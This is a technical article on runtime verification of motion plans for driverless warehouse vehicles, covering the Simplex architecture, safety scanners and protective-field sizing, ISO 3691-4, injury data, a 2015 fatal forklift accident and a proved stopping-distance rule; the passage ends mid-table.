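# Runtime verification of motion plans for autonomous warehouse vehicles

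## What the planner does and what the verifier does

In runtime verification, software checks a motion plan before the vehicle executes it. The planner searches for a motion that completes the vehicle's task. The verifier, a separate component, tests that one motion against fixed rules and accepts or rejects it. If the verifier rejects the motion, the vehicle runs a fallback, usually braking to a stop. "Vehicle" covers any driverless machine on the warehouse floor, including those sold as automated guided vehicles, autonomous mobile robots or autonomous forklifts.

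*Coordinating Hundreds of Cooperative, Autonomous Vehicles in Warehouses* (Wurman, D'Andrea and Mountz, 2008) traces autonomous vehicles back to the 1950s. For decades they mostly hauled very heavy loads, such as engine blocks and rolls of uncut paper. The paper describes the Kiva system, later Amazon Robotics, which could put 500 or more small vehicles in one building. Its first permanent installation opened in 2006. Planners have since become more complicated, and some now contain learned models that nobody can read line by line. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of machines that run on such models, describes an arrangement in which a learned policy proposes actions and an independent mechanism authorises them. Control engineers used much the same arrangement in the 1990s.

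### From an order to turning wheels

Suppose an order calls for a pallet. In Kiva's design, a central program called the Job Manager chooses the vehicle, the load and the destination. (Kiva's vehicles lift shelving units about 0.9 metres square, but the same layers apply to vehicles that carry pallets.) The vehicle's software splits the task into steps: drive to the rack, lift, drive to the dock, lower. It then plans a route, which is a sequence of aisles and crossings without times. The next layer turns the first few metres of the route into a trajectory, which specifies the vehicle's position and speed at every moment. The lowest layer, a controller, converts the trajectory into wheel commands and keeps correcting them as the vehicle drifts off the path.

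Suppose the vehicle that fetches this pallet has a top speed of 1.5 metres per second (m/s), a brisk walking pace. It accelerates at no more than 0.5 m/s² and makes a new decision every 0.1 seconds. Its guaranteed braking, the deceleration it can deliver with any permitted load on any permitted floor, is 1.5 m/s², though it may brake harder in better conditions. At these rates, it takes three seconds to reach top speed and one second to stop from it. At top speed it covers 15 centimetres between decisions.

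A verifier could run at any of these layers. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) outlines an unmanned aircraft with a monitor at each one, from the allocation of missions down to the control loop that keeps the aircraft stable. For a warehouse vehicle, the useful place is between the trajectory and the wheels. A route doesn't include speeds, so a verifier can't use it to tell whether the vehicle could stop in time, and a single wheel command covers only the next tenth of a second.

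### What reaches the verifier

The verifier takes three inputs: the proposed trajectory, the state estimate and the vehicle's limits. The state estimate is the system's current estimate of the vehicle's position, its load and what is around it. The limits are how hard the vehicle can brake, how tightly it can turn and how much it can carry at a given height.

*Real-time safety assessment of trajectories for autonomous driving* (Dinh, Romano et al., 2021) describes a prototype of this kind, built for road cars at the company IVEX. For each point on a proposed trajectory, the checker computes where every surrounding object could be by then, using assumed bounds on its speed, acceleration and braking. It looks up which rules apply in that situation and returns a list of violations. Other components weigh the violations and choose among the candidate trajectories. If none is safe enough, they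 select an emergency manoeuvre from a library prepared in advance.

The rules are invariants, conditions that must hold at every moment, and for warehouse vehicles there are three kinds. A collision invariant requires that the vehicle can stop before reaching the nearest obstacle. A speed invariant requires it to stay under the limit for its zone, its load and the curve it is on. A stability invariant requires the forces from braking, turning and lifting to stay below the point at which the vehicle tips or drops its load.

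The collision invariant has to cover more than the present moment. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving toward it at 100 miles per hour. The car still satisfies the rule "do not touch the wall", but no driver could prevent the crash. They therefore separate the states that break no rule now from the smaller set of states in which the vehicle can keep obeying the rules forever. A verifier has to keep the vehicle inside the smaller set, and the simplest way to show that a ground vehicle is in it is to show that the vehicle can still stop. The verifier therefore checks the next slice of the proposed plan followed by a stop. For the example warehouse vehicle at top speed, that means 0.1 seconds of driving as planned and then about one second of braking, all of it clear of obstacles.

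### The Simplex pattern

Engineers call this way of surrounding a doubtful component with trusted ones the Simplex architecture. Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains it with the example of a very fast sorting program that nobody has managed to prove correct and a slow one, bubble sort, that has been proved correct. The fast program runs inside a guard that allows it to reorder the items but not to add, delete or change any. When it finishes, a single pass through its output checks that the items are in order. If they are not, or if the fast program overruns its time, bubble sort does the job. The output is then correct whatever the fast program does, and Sha points out that the guarantee would hold even if a human replaced the fast program.

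A single pass can check whether a list is sorted, but there is often no test for whether a steering command is correct. Sha proposes a weaker test, which checks whether the trusted controller could still recover from the state that follows the command. The system rejects any command that fails this test and accepts the rest, though they may not be correct. The Boeing 777 follows this principle. Its normal flight controller is new and elaborate, while its secondary controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747, which had more than 25 years of service. The new controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the old one can handle.

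In a warehouse vehicle, the planner is the complex, untrusted component and the brakes are the simple, trusted fallback. *A Formal Safety Net for Waypoint Following in Ground Robots* (Bohrer, Tan and colleagues, 2019) treats each decision of the driving software as an untrusted suggestion. For the robot to be safe, only the condition that the monitor tests and the fallback (in this case, braking at the maximum rate) have to be correct. A maker can then replace the planner without repeating the safety proof, and, as Hobbs and colleagues note, the proof gets no harder as the planner grows more complex. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) removes the need to verify the fallback controller in advance by checking its proposals at run time as well.

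The pattern has already been used in aircraft. In May 2016 an F-16 student pilot passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic ground-collision system, which the US Air Force had begun to install in 2014, rolled the wings level and pulled up. In this case, the pilot was the untrusted controller. Hobbs and colleagues report that the designers ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions, because pilots would switch off a system that took control without cause. One pilot thought a single false pull-up would be enough. Warehouse operators have a similar but weaker temptation to switch off a verifier that keeps stopping a vehicle unnecessarily.

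According to Sha, the guarantee holds only if faults in the untrusted software cannot corrupt the trusted part, and the trusted part runs on time and keeps working through every fault the designers have assumed. A verifier that freezes when the planner uses up the vehicle's processor would not meet these conditions. Designs differ in when they return control to the planner. In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), the decision module does so once the system is safe and stable. Other designs keep the vehicle stopped until a separate condition is met, such as a person looking at the vehicle and releasing it.

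### Checks and filters

The verifier described so far only accepts or rejects the planner's output. Many systems with the same purpose alter the command instead, and engineers call these safety filters. In the version that Hobbs and colleagues describe, the filter receives the planner's command *u*<sub>des</sub> and, from all commands that satisfy the safety constraints, outputs the command *u* that minimises ‖*u* − *u*<sub>des</sub>‖², the squared difference between the two. If the planner commands 1.5 m/s towards a blind crossing and that is too fast, a verifier that only accepts or rejects orders a stop, whereas a filter might reduce the speed to 1.1 m/s.

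Nav2, an open-source navigation package for robots, includes a Collision Monitor that reads the sensors directly, bypassing the planner and its map, and limits the speed commands on their way to the wheels. The developers' announcement, *[Nav2] Collision Monitor for Emergency-Stopping*, says the monitor can stop the robot, slow it down, or scale its speed so that it always stays a set number of seconds away from a collision. The monitor does a similar job to a safety scanner but runs on an ordinary processor. The companion Collision Detector sends a message when it finds an object in a zone the user has set, but doesn't change the robot's speed.

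Filters give smoother driving than a component that switches between the planner's command and full braking, which can flip back and forth, wearing out the brakes and jolting the load. But a filter has to solve an optimisation problem in every cycle. According to *Physical AI*, this requires fresh state estimates with justified error bounds, a corrective action that exists, and a fallback for when the optimisation fails. A filter therefore still needs something like a plain check behind it. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) finds this arrangement in road vehicles, which use filtering for small deviations and switch to a backup for serious ones.

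Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Backup-Based Safety Filters*, compare three designs that all rely on a known backup manoeuvre:

| Design | What it decides in each cycle |
|---|---|
| Model predictive shielding | Accept or reject the planner's command for one more cycle |
| gatekeeper | How long the planner may keep control before the backup takes over |
| Backup control barrier function | Which safe command lies closest to the planner's |

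Gatekeeper provably leaves the planner alone wherever model predictive shielding does, so model predictive shielding, which is a plain yes-or-no check, interferes at least as often. Both methods belong to a family that can be too cautious because the check tests the backup manoeuvre more than the plan. For example, a planned curve may pass well clear of a pillar, but if the backup is to brake in a straight line, and a straight line from halfway round the curve ends at the pillar, the check rejects a good plan. Letting the verifier look for a better way to stop would help, but it would add a small search to the check.

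A plain check is easier to reason about than a filter, because a filter also does some of the planning. If a filter changes the speed from 1.5 m/s to 1.1 m/s, the vehicle follows a motion that the planner did not propose and reaches the crossing later.

### Why testing a motion is easier than finding one

If the verifier cuts a trajectory into *n* short segments and represents the surroundings as *m* obstacles, it needs at most *n* × *m* geometric tests to check every segment against every obstacle. For the example vehicle, a five-second trajectory with one segment per decision cycle has 50 segments, so 30 obstacles require at most 1,500 tests. Dinh and colleagues measured the computing time of their own, more elaborate check on one core of an automotive microcontroller. The time grew linearly with the number of obstacles. Checking a five-second trajectory among 30 obstacles took less than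 40 milliseconds, and new data arrived every 100 milliseconds. These measurements cover only speed. Because a simulator supplied perfect information about the surroundings, they don't show how the checker handles bad sensor data.

If the planner can choose among three accelerations and three steering angles at each of the 50 steps in the same five seconds, there are 9<sup>50</sup> possible motions, or about 5 × 10<sup>47</sup>. It also has to find one that gets the pallet to the dock quickly. No planner tries them all. Instead, planners sample, prune and follow rules of thumb about which motions look promising, and these shortcuts make their code long and hard to prove correct.

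Planning motion for many bodies on one floor is provably hard. In 1984 Hopcroft, Schwartz and Sharir proved that the "warehouseman's problem" is PSPACE-hard. The problem is to decide whether rectangular objects in a rectangular room can all be slid to their assigned places without overlapping. PSPACE-hard means at least as hard as every problem that can be solved using memory that grows at most polynomially with the size of the input, however long the computation takes. No known method for such problems avoids exponential running time in the worst case. The original proof needed some objects whose sides grow in proportion to the room. *PSPACE-Completeness of Sliding-Block Puzzles and Other Problems* extends the result to a floor packed with one-by-two dominoes, though a simple polynomial-time method exists for one-by-one squares.

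The theorem does not imply that planning is hard for a single vehicle on an open floor. *On the Parameterized Complexity of Motion Planning for Rectangular Robots* (2024) cites earlier results that planning takes on the order of *n*³ steps for two discs among *n* walls, and on the order of *n*<sup>*k*</sup> for *k* robots. The second bound is polynomial for any fixed number of robots but useless in practice for several hundred. In the verifier's bound, *n* is instead the length of the plan, and in some of these puzzles the shortest solution has exponentially many moves, so checking it can also take exponentially long. A verifier that looks only a few seconds ahead never has to check such a long plan. For one forklift, the verifier's advantage therefore comes mostly from having a single candidate to test and nothing to optimise.

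The verifier can be kept small. Dinh and colleagues wrote their rules in a formal language, ran a solver to find any situation in which two rules conflict, and generated the checking code from the result. The code is a decision tree of known maximum depth, which bounds its running time. An engineer can read the rules and dispute them, which is hardly possible with a planner that contains a neural network.

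A small verifier also cannot propose a better route, and a plan to stay parked satisfies every collision rule. Bohrer and colleagues remark that a motionless robot is technically safe but useless. Errors in the state estimate do more harm. *Silent Failures in Physical AI* (Or, 2026) describes a robot in a warehouse aisle that is moving at 1.2 m/s and needs 0.95 metres to stop, including a margin. Its view is blocked, and only 0.8 metres ahead are reliably clear. If the map is out of date and still shows open floor, a check that relies on the map passes the command. The arithmetic in the check is correct, but the verifier has passed a trajectory that is unsafe in the real situation, which is called a false acceptance.

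Bohrer and colleagues' simulations give some idea of how often the world departs from a verifier's assumptions. Their monitor separately tested whether the driving software's decision was admissible and whether the simulated car was moving as the proof assumed. Across the automatic controllers, decisions failed the first test between 0.1% and 4.7% of the time. The assumptions about the car's motion failed far more often, from about 4% of the time for the best controller at about 4 m/s up to 66% at nearly 30 m/s. When they failed, the car braked and broke no safety rule, but the proof did not cover those cases.

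## The safety scanner on today's vehicles, and accidents it did not prevent

Driverless vehicles that share a floor with people usually have a simple verifier already, made up of a laser scanner near the floor and a safety controller. The controller stops the vehicle when anything enters a set area ahead, called the protective field. The scanner has no map and receives no trajectory from the planner, so the system reacts only to what is in front of the vehicle at that moment.

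### From a light pulse to a stop

*nanoScan3 Pro I/O* (2024), a manual from the German sensor maker SICK, describes a small scanner that sends out pulses of infrared light and times their return. A pulse that comes back after 8.7 nanoseconds has hit something 1.3 metres away. A rotating mirror spreads the pulses over a flat fan of up to 275 degrees. If the scanner detects an object inside the protective field or a fault in itself, it switches off a pair of electrical outputs, and the vehicle must stop if either output goes off.

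In *An Industrial Perspective on Multi-Agent Decision Making for Interoperable Robot Navigation* (2023), Van Duijkeren, Palmieri and colleagues at Bosch, which builds such vehicles, place the safety controller between the motion planner and the motors. The controller is often a programmable logic controller, an industrial computer that runs a short fixed program. It overrides any motion command when the field is not clear, which makes the arrangement a very basic form of the Simplex pattern.

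Because the fan is flat, it must be low enough to detect a person lying on the floor. On a vehicle, SICK allows a height of at most 200 millimetres and considers 150 millimetres suitable in many cases. At that height the scanner detects a standing person by the legs. It doesn't detect transparent objects, or anything that hangs entirely above the fan.

### How long the field has to be

The field must be at least as long as the vehicle's stopping distance, plus some margin. For a vehicle with speed *v*, total response time *t*, braking *b* and margin *Z*, the length is

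*L* = *vt* + *v*²/(2*b*) + *Z*

Here *vt* is the distance the vehicle covers before the brakes act, and *v*²/(2*b*) is the distance it covers while braking. SICK's formula has the same parts, but its braking distance comes from the vehicle's documentation.

The example vehicle brakes at 1.5 m/s². Suppose the scanner takes 0.1 seconds to respond, and the controller and brakes take another 0.1 seconds. At 1.5 m/s, the vehicle travels 0.30 metres before it begins to brake and 0.75 metres while braking, so its stopping distance is 1.05 metres.

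The margin has several parts. One covers error in the scanner's distance readings. The manual for another SICK scanner, the S300, in the copy on ManualsHive, sets it at 10 centimetres. Another part protects feet. The scanner detects a leg above the foot, and the toes may stick out towards the vehicle, so SICK adds 15 centimetres as a flat rate if the vehicle's body sits less than 12 centimetres above the floor. SICK also adds an allowance for worn brakes, which the example vehicle doesn't need if its guaranteed braking already takes wear into account. With a margin of 25 centimetres, the field lengths are:

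| Speed | Distance before braking | Braking distance | Margin | Field length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 m/s | 0.06 m | 0.03 m | 0.25 m | 0.34 m |
| 0.75 m/s | 0.15 m | 0.19 m | 0.25 m | 0.59 m |
| 1.5 m/s | 0.30 m | 0.75 m | 0.25 m | 1.30 m |

Retroreflectors, which send light straight back to its source, can distort the readings. If one is within six metres of the field, SICK adds another 35 centimetres, which brings the longest field to 1.65 metres. Some warehouses have reflectors throughout because their vehicles navigate by them.

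DGUV, the association of Germany's statutory accident insurers, studied the mistakes people make when sizing these fields on transport vehicles. It found scanner readings very imprecise at the fringes and tells installers to include the manufacturer's margin.

Doubling the speed quadruples the braking distance, so the scanner's range limits how fast a vehicle may drive. The nanoScan3's protective field reaches 3 metres at most. With the response time, braking and margin used here, a vehicle that relies on it can't safely exceed about 2.6 m/s, however good its planner is.

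The response time also depends on how the installer sets up the scanner. To avoid stops caused by stray light, installers can require the scanner to detect an object in several rotations in a row before it switches off its outputs. SICK's *The perfect size of the protective field on an industrial autonomous vehicle* explains that each extra rotation slows the response. If a rotation takes 30 milliseconds, the protective field must be 4.5 centimetres longer for each extra rotation at 1.5 m/s.

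The calculation leaves out the person's speed. SICK assumes that a person in the vehicle's path recognises the danger and stands still. For fixed machines, it instead assumes that the person keeps approaching at 1.6 m/s. Someone walking towards the example vehicle at that speed would meet it about 0.4 seconds after entering the 1.30-metre field, while the vehicle was still moving at more than 1.1 m/s.

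### Switching fields and checking the speed

With a single field of 1.30 metres, the vehicle could never pull up to a rack, because the rack would trigger a stop. The scanner therefore stores several fields, and the safety controller selects one based on the speed measured by encoders at the wheels. SICK's *SAFETY BEYOND LIMITS*, a sales brochure, advertises up to 128 fields that installers can match to particular speeds, loads or curves.

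Each field is long enough only up to a certain speed. If a fault leaves the 0.59-metre field active while the example vehicle drives at 1.5 m/s, the scanner correctly detects an obstacle at 0.59 metres, but the vehicle still hits it at about 1.2 m/s. Overspeed detection prevents this by comparing the measured speed with the limit for the active field and stopping the vehicle if it exceeds that limit.

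The controller has to switch to a longer field before the vehicle speeds up, because a person may already be standing in that field when it becomes active. A short circuit on the scanner's inputs can select the wrong field, so SICK recommends protecting the cables or having the scanner check that the fields follow one another in the expected order. SICK also requires the circuit that selects the field to be as reliable as the safety function it serves.

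### What the standard and EU law require

ISO 3691-4 is the international safety standard for driverless industrial trucks, from small carts to autonomous mobile robots. The current edition, ISO's *Industrial trucks* (2023), replaced the first, published in 2020. It has separate clauses on braking, overspeed detection, speed and stability (with tilt tests), detection of people in the path, and control system reliability. Pilz, which makes safety controls, states in *Updated edition of ISO 3691-4 published* (2023) that the standard applies to companies that operate vehicles as well as those that build them.

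*ISO 3691-4:2020 A Standard for Automated Guided Vehicles*, a guide by the German testing company TÜV Rheinland, explains the main requirements of the first edition. A vehicle must stop before any rigid part of the vehicle or its load touches a stationary person. The older European standard, EN 1525, required only that the sensor generate a signal enabling the brakes to stop the vehicle. A maker now has to assess the whole chain, from the sensor to the brakes.

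The 2020 edition lists 27 safety functions and gives a minimum performance level for each. Performance levels run from a to e and rate how rarely a safety function fails dangerously. Person detection and brake control both need level d, which means an average of less than one dangerous failure per million hours, or about one in 114 years of continuous operation. Parking brake control needs only level b, and the edition gives no level for steering. These levels concern failures of the control system, so a working scanner that points away from a person still meets level d.

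The speed limit depends on the space around the vehicle and on whether person detection is active. A vehicle may drive at its full rated speed if detection is active and there is more than half a metre of clearance ahead and on both sides. The limit is 0.3 m/s if the vehicle mutes detection, for example so that a forklift can drive up to a pallet without stopping. TÜV Rheinland also points out that the standard does not cover people who approach the vehicle or step sideways into its path. These details come from the 2020 edition, and ISO has since updated the relevant clauses.

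ISO links the standard to the EU's 2006 Machinery Directive in the final draft of the 2023 edition. Regulation (EU) 2023/1230, as corrected in 2023, replaces that directive from 20 January 2027. Its rules for autonomous mobile machinery require each machine either to work in an enclosed zone, with guards or protective devices around it, or to carry devices that detect people and other obstacles nearby. Where relevant, the machine also needs a function that lets a human supervisor receive information from it remotely and stop it, start it or move it to a safe position. A vehicle can meet both rules without any check on its planned trajectory.

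### A check that never receives the plan

A trajectory verifier checks where the vehicle is going to be, while the scanner checks only whether the space ahead is empty now. Suppose the example vehicle is driving towards a rack at 1.5 m/s, and the plan is to start slowing down 1.2 metres from the rack and then turn left. The plan is safe because the vehicle could stop within 1.05 metres at any point, so a verifier that had the plan could let the vehicle continue. But the scanner's 1.30-metre field touches the rack just before the vehicle begins to slow down, and the controller stops it.

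The scanner can also react later than a verifier would. If a person is standing in the side aisle, the field doesn't reach them until the vehicle has begun to turn. A verifier could reject the turn before it starts, provided another sensor had reported the person. Fields shaped for curves help with both problems, but a field chosen from the current steering angle still follows the vehicle's current turn, not the one it will make in two seconds.

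However, because the scanner takes its own measurements many times a second instead of relying on the plan, an out-of-date map cannot cause a false acceptance.

The scanner receives no information about the plan, but it strongly influences what the planner should propose. According to Van Duijkeren and colleagues, older automated guided vehicles rely on the safety system to brake for obstacles, while the planners of newer mobile robots are designed to keep the protective fields clear.

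The example vehicle takes four seconds to brake from 1.5 m/s and get back up to speed, and in that time it covers a distance that would otherwise have taken two. A needless stop therefore delays it by two seconds, even if it can set off again at once. Slowing to 0.75 m/s and speeding up again delays it by only half a second. To make vehicles slow down early, installers set up a warning field, which on the nanoScan3 can reach 10 metres. When something enters it, the vehicle slows and the controller switches to a shorter protective field, which often stays clear, so the vehicle doesn't have to stop. The warning field has no performance level, so nobody may rely on it to protect people.

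The width of the field also limits the planner. SICK adds the margins for measurement error and people's feet on both sides, so a vehicle that is one metre wide with its load needs a field 1.5 metres wide. If the planner chooses a path that passes 20 centimetres from a row of rack uprights, the vehicle will stop at the first one, although it would have cleared them all.

The planner effectively has to treat the protective field as part of the vehicle's body, and the field gets longer as the vehicle speeds up. The example vehicle must slow to about 0.3 m/s before it can come within 40 centimetres of a rack without muting the scanner. The trade-press article *How AGV protective fields influence productivity* recommends keeping fields as short as possible, so that vehicles can work closer together, drive faster and stop less often for people nearby. To shorten the field safely, a vehicle must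 respond faster or brake harder, and harder braking puts more strain on the load.

### What the injury figures can tell

*Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (Sanders and colleagues, 2024) identified 77 robot accidents from 2015 to 2022 in the Severe Injury Reports of the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which cover injuries such as amputations and those that put a worker in hospital. Mobile robots accounted for 23 of the accidents and 27 injuries, mainly fractures to the legs and feet. Stationary robots accounted for the other 54 accidents and 66 injuries, mainly finger amputations and fractures to the head and torso.

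The researchers then analysed the written account in each report for patterns in what the worker was doing, what set off the accident and what contributed to it. They set some categories in advance and drew others from the accounts. They concluded that collision-avoidance systems need to detect individual limbs, and that the reports should be more structured and detailed.

Broken legs and feet are the injuries one would expect when a low, heavy vehicle hits someone or runs over a foot, which the scanner is meant to prevent. The totals don't show why it failed to do so in these 23 accidents. The worker may have stepped into the path when the vehicle was already too close to stop. The vehicle may have muted its detection to dock, or it may not have had a certified scanner. Each cause would need a different remedy. Suresh, Konda and colleagues (2026), in *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation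 Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020*, note that Sanders and colleagues did not examine robot types, operating conditions and specific hazards in detail.

Suresh and colleagues instead studied workers' compensation claims from Ohio. A keyword search found 2,399 possible cases, and three reviewers read each description and confirmed that 1,076 involved a robot. Only 64 of these (5.9%) involved a mobile robot. Most of the claims were for much milder injuries than those in the OSHA reports, and 85% required only medical care or at most a week off work. In one case, a wheel ran over the hand of an employee who was working on an automated guided vehicle and had reached underneath it for a safety switch, outside the area that a protective field in front of the vehicle would cover.

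Both sources probably miss cases. Schoonover, Rappin and colleagues point out in *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations to Improve the Safety of New Types of Robots* that US injury records have no standard code for robots, so researchers have to search for words such as "robot" or "AGV". Such a search would probably miss an employer's report that said only that "a cart" hit someone.

An even larger gap is that neither count comes with a measure of exposure, such as the number of vehicles in use or the hours they ran. Twenty-three accidents in eight years is about three a year. If a hypothetical fleet of 5,000 vehicles each ran for 4,000 hours a year, that would be one severe accident in about 7 million hours. With 50,000 vehicles, it would be one in 70 million. The counts are consistent with either fleet size. Without exposure data, comparing the 23 accidents with the 3,046 severe injuries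 that OSHA attributes to being struck by objects or equipment in 2022 and 2023 doesn't show that driverless vehicles are safer, because there may simply be fewer of them.

Yearly robot claims in Ohio fell by 51% over the 20 years, but this is weak evidence about warehouse vehicles because most of the claims involved fixed robots in factories. Companies were installing more robots during that time, so the risk per robot may have fallen even further. Suresh and colleagues suggest that new safety standards helped.

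The counts therefore can't establish how well the scanners work, but an investigation report with enough detail about a single accident can at least show what a particular check missed.

### A death under raised forks

On 9 December 2015, a driverless forklift killed a 45-year-old dock coordinator at a water bottling plant in Washington State. *Warehouse Worker Crushed by Forks of Laser Guided Vehicle*, the state investigators' account in the online safety library eLCOSH, describes how they believe it happened. The account is based on preliminary data, and no witness saw the forks come down.

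The plant used laser-guided vehicles to move pallets of bottled water. When a vehicle's sensors detected an object or worker in its path, the vehicle stopped and sounded an alarm until someone removed the obstacle. The obstacle was often a long strip of plastic wrap that had torn off a pallet, stuck to the forks, and hung into the detection field.

That day an alarm went off, probably because of one of these strips. The manufacturer's manual required workers to trigger an emergency stop before removing an obstacle. The vehicle would then stay stopped until someone reset it by hand. Without the emergency stop, it would resume work as soon as its field was clear. The investigators believe the coordinator didn't trigger the emergency stop. To reach the plastic, he probably bent or knelt under the raised forks, in a place the sensors did not cover.

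When he pulled the plastic out, the scanner's field was clear and the vehicle resumed its task. The forks came down and crushed him against the cover of a wheel. Another worker heard noises over the radio, looked into the warehouse and saw him slumped over the vehicle. The vehicle then began to move again, and the other worker ran over and triggered the emergency stop.

As far as the account shows, the sensors worked. They detected the plastic, the vehicle stopped, and they correctly signalled that the plastic had gone. The control system then treated a clear field as permission to move, although a clear field meant only that the area the sensors covered was empty.

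The usual collision invariant, that the vehicle can stop before it reaches the nearest obstacle, would not have saved him, because the vehicle was standing still and the forks killed him as they came down. To prevent his death, a verifier would have had to treat the lowering of the forks as a proposed motion and check that the space below them was empty. With only the existing sensors, it would have detected no obstacle there and passed the motion, a false acceptance. It would have needed a sensor aimed at that space, such as a camera or a second scanner on the mast. A simple sensor might not have distinguished a kneeling man from a strip of plastic, but the verifier could have kept the forks still in either case.

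A different invariant requires that after a protective stop nothing on the vehicle moves until a person has pressed a reset button. The controller doesn't have to know where anyone is, only whether there has been a stop and whether someone has pressed the button since. SICK builds this function into its scanner and calls it a restart interlock. The button has to be outside the danger area and out of reach of anyone inside it, and the person who presses it must be able to see the whole area. SICK lists the interlock as a suitable measure where people can stay between the protective device and the hazard without being detected, and the coordinator was in such a place. With an interlock, removing the plastic would not have restarted the vehicle, though he could still have died if a colleague had pressed the button without looking.

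The bottling plant's vehicles could be locked in the same way, but only if a worker triggered the emergency stop first. The investigators advise employers to put the manufacturer's requirements into their written procedures, train workers in them and carry out spot checks, which would leave this arrangement in place. But the vehicle already carried signs warning people not to stand under the raised forks, and state rules already required employers to keep workers out from under them. Other employees said the plastic strips often set off alarms, so it was easy to foresee that someone in a hurry would pull one out. The 2023 edition of the ISO standard covers misuse that a manufacturer can reasonably foresee, and it has a clause on avoiding automatic restart.

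With an interlock on every stop, however, a vehicle that had stopped for someone crossing the aisle would wait there until a person came to release it, and workers who press a reset button dozens of times a day may no longer look before pressing it. In this case, it would have been enough to require a manual reset only when a vehicle stops with its forks raised. A vehicle that stops with its forks down could continue once the field is clear. The controller would need one more input, the height of the forks, which an automated forklift must already measure to put a pallet on a shelf.

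## A proved rule for stopping in time

The scanner manual's formula for the length of the protective field covers one stop on a straight line. A vehicle makes ten decisions a second for years, often on curves, and people keep walking while it brakes. Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues proved in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (2016) that a similar formula, checked before every command, keeps a robot from driving into anything for as long as it runs, provided the robot and the obstacles behave as modeled. They used a theorem prover, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from fixed rules of logic.

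### The distance to a fixed rack

Suppose the vehicle is driving straight towards a rack at speed *v*, and the planner proposes a command for the next cycle. The check uses three limits: the maximum acceleration *A*, the guaranteed braking *b*, and the longest time *ε* that can pass before the vehicle reacts again, including delays in the sensors and brakes. It assumes the worst command, accelerating at *A* for the whole cycle.

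In that cycle the vehicle covers *εv* + *Aε*²/2 and reaches a speed of *v* + *Aε*. To stop from there, it needs another (*v* + *Aε*)²/(2*b*). Adding the two distances and collecting terms gives the rule for the distance *d* to the rack:

*d* > *v*²/(2*b*) + (*A*/*b* + 1)(*Aε*²/2 + *εv*)

The first term is the braking distance from the present speed. The second is the distance covered during the cycle, multiplied by *A*/*b* + 1. The 1 accounts for that distance itself, and *A*/*b* for the extra braking distance caused by speeding up.

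For the example vehicle at 1.5 m/s, *A* is 0.5 m/s², *b* is 1.5 m/s² and *ε* is 0.1 seconds. In the worst case, the vehicle covers 0.15 metres during the cycle and then needs 0.80 metres to stop from 1.55 m/s, so the rack must be more than 0.95 metres away. This distance is about 5 centimetres longer than necessary because the vehicle's top speed is 1.5 m/s and the rule has no term for a top speed.

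With the scanner's slower response, *ε* = 0.2, the rule requires 1.16 metres, 11 centimetres more than the scanner formula gives. The rule requires more because it allows for a vehicle that is still speeding up until the brakes act, while the scanner formula assumes that the vehicle holds its speed.

Mitsch and colleagues treat the robot as a single point. To apply the rule to a real vehicle, engineers enlarge every obstacle by the vehicle's shape, including any load that sticks out.

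### Why one check covers the next cycle

The proof relies on the invariant *d* > *v*²/(2*b*), which means the rack is farther away than the vehicle's braking distance. The rule for commands is stricter, because the invariant must still hold when the cycle ends.

Suppose the rack is 1.00 metre ahead and the planner proposes to hold the speed at 1.5 m/s. The command passes, because 1.00 is more than 0.95. A tenth of a second later, 0.85 metres remain and the braking distance is 0.75 metres, so the invariant still holds. The same command now fails, because 0.85 is less than 0.95. The vehicle brakes for 0.75 metres and stops 10 centimetres from the rack.

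The general argument has the same two cases. If the command passes the check, there is enough room for the worst cycle and the stop after it, so the invariant holds one cycle later. If the command fails, the vehicle brakes, and the distance to the rack shrinks by exactly as much as the remaining braking distance does, so the invariant still holds. A vehicle that starts at rest without touching anything satisfies the invariant, so it still satisfies it after any number of cycles. The check therefore only needs to cover one cycle and the stop after it.

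This takes only school algebra on a straight line, but curves require the theorem prover because the distance to an obstacle changes in a more complicated way. Mitsch and colleagues modeled the robot as a hybrid system, which combines decisions at separate moments with continuous motion between them. They stated the theorem in differential dynamic logic, where the formula *F* → [*α*]*G* means that if *F* holds at the start, *G* holds after every possible run of the program *α*. Here *F* means the robot is at rest, *α* is the endless loop of deciding and moving, and *G* means there is no collision.

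To avoid calculating with sines and cosines, the researchers proved only that the robot, whatever arc it follows, stays inside a square around its starting point with sides twice as long as the distance it has driven. This was enough to prove the rule for every arc. Their prover, KeYmaera, completed 85% of the steps automatically, but they had to supply the invariants. The proof uses symbols for the limits, so it holds for any acceleration, braking and reaction time, and a manufacturer only has to fill in the numbers.

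### When the obstacle is a person

A person can walk towards the vehicle while it finishes its cycle and brakes. This takes *ε* + (*v* + *Aε*)/*b* seconds, or 1.13 seconds for the example vehicle. If *V* is the highest speed at which the person may move, the rule needs one more term:

*V*(*ε* + (*v* + *Aε*)/*b*)

At 1.6 m/s, the speed SICK assumes for people approaching fixed machines, the person covers 1.81 metres in that time. The total distance rises from 0.95 to 2.77 metres.

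| Vehicle speed | Distance to a fixed rack | Distance to a person who may walk at 1.6 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 m/s | 0.07 m | 0.61 m |
| 0.75 m/s | 0.29 m | 1.30 m |
| 1.5 m/s | 0.95 m | 2.77 m |

These distances don't include margins for sensor errors. With the slower response of the scanner and its controller, the distance at full speed would be 3.19 metres, more than the 3 metres the nanoScan3's protective field can cover.

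The longer distance gives passive safety: the vehicle is at rest before any contact occurs. A person may still walk into it once it has stopped. Aniculaesei, Arnsberger and colleagues (2016), in *Towards the Verification of Safety-critical Autonomous Systems in Dynamic Environments*, credit the definition to Maček and colleagues, who count a state as safe if the vehicle has at least one way to brake that stays free of collisions until it stops. Mitsch and colleagues proved rules for four kinds of safety, each with its own assumptions about people:

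| Kind of safety | What the vehicle guarantees | What people must do |
|---|---|---|
| Static | It never hits a stationary obstacle | Stand still |
| Passive | It is at rest before any contact | Move no faster than *V* |
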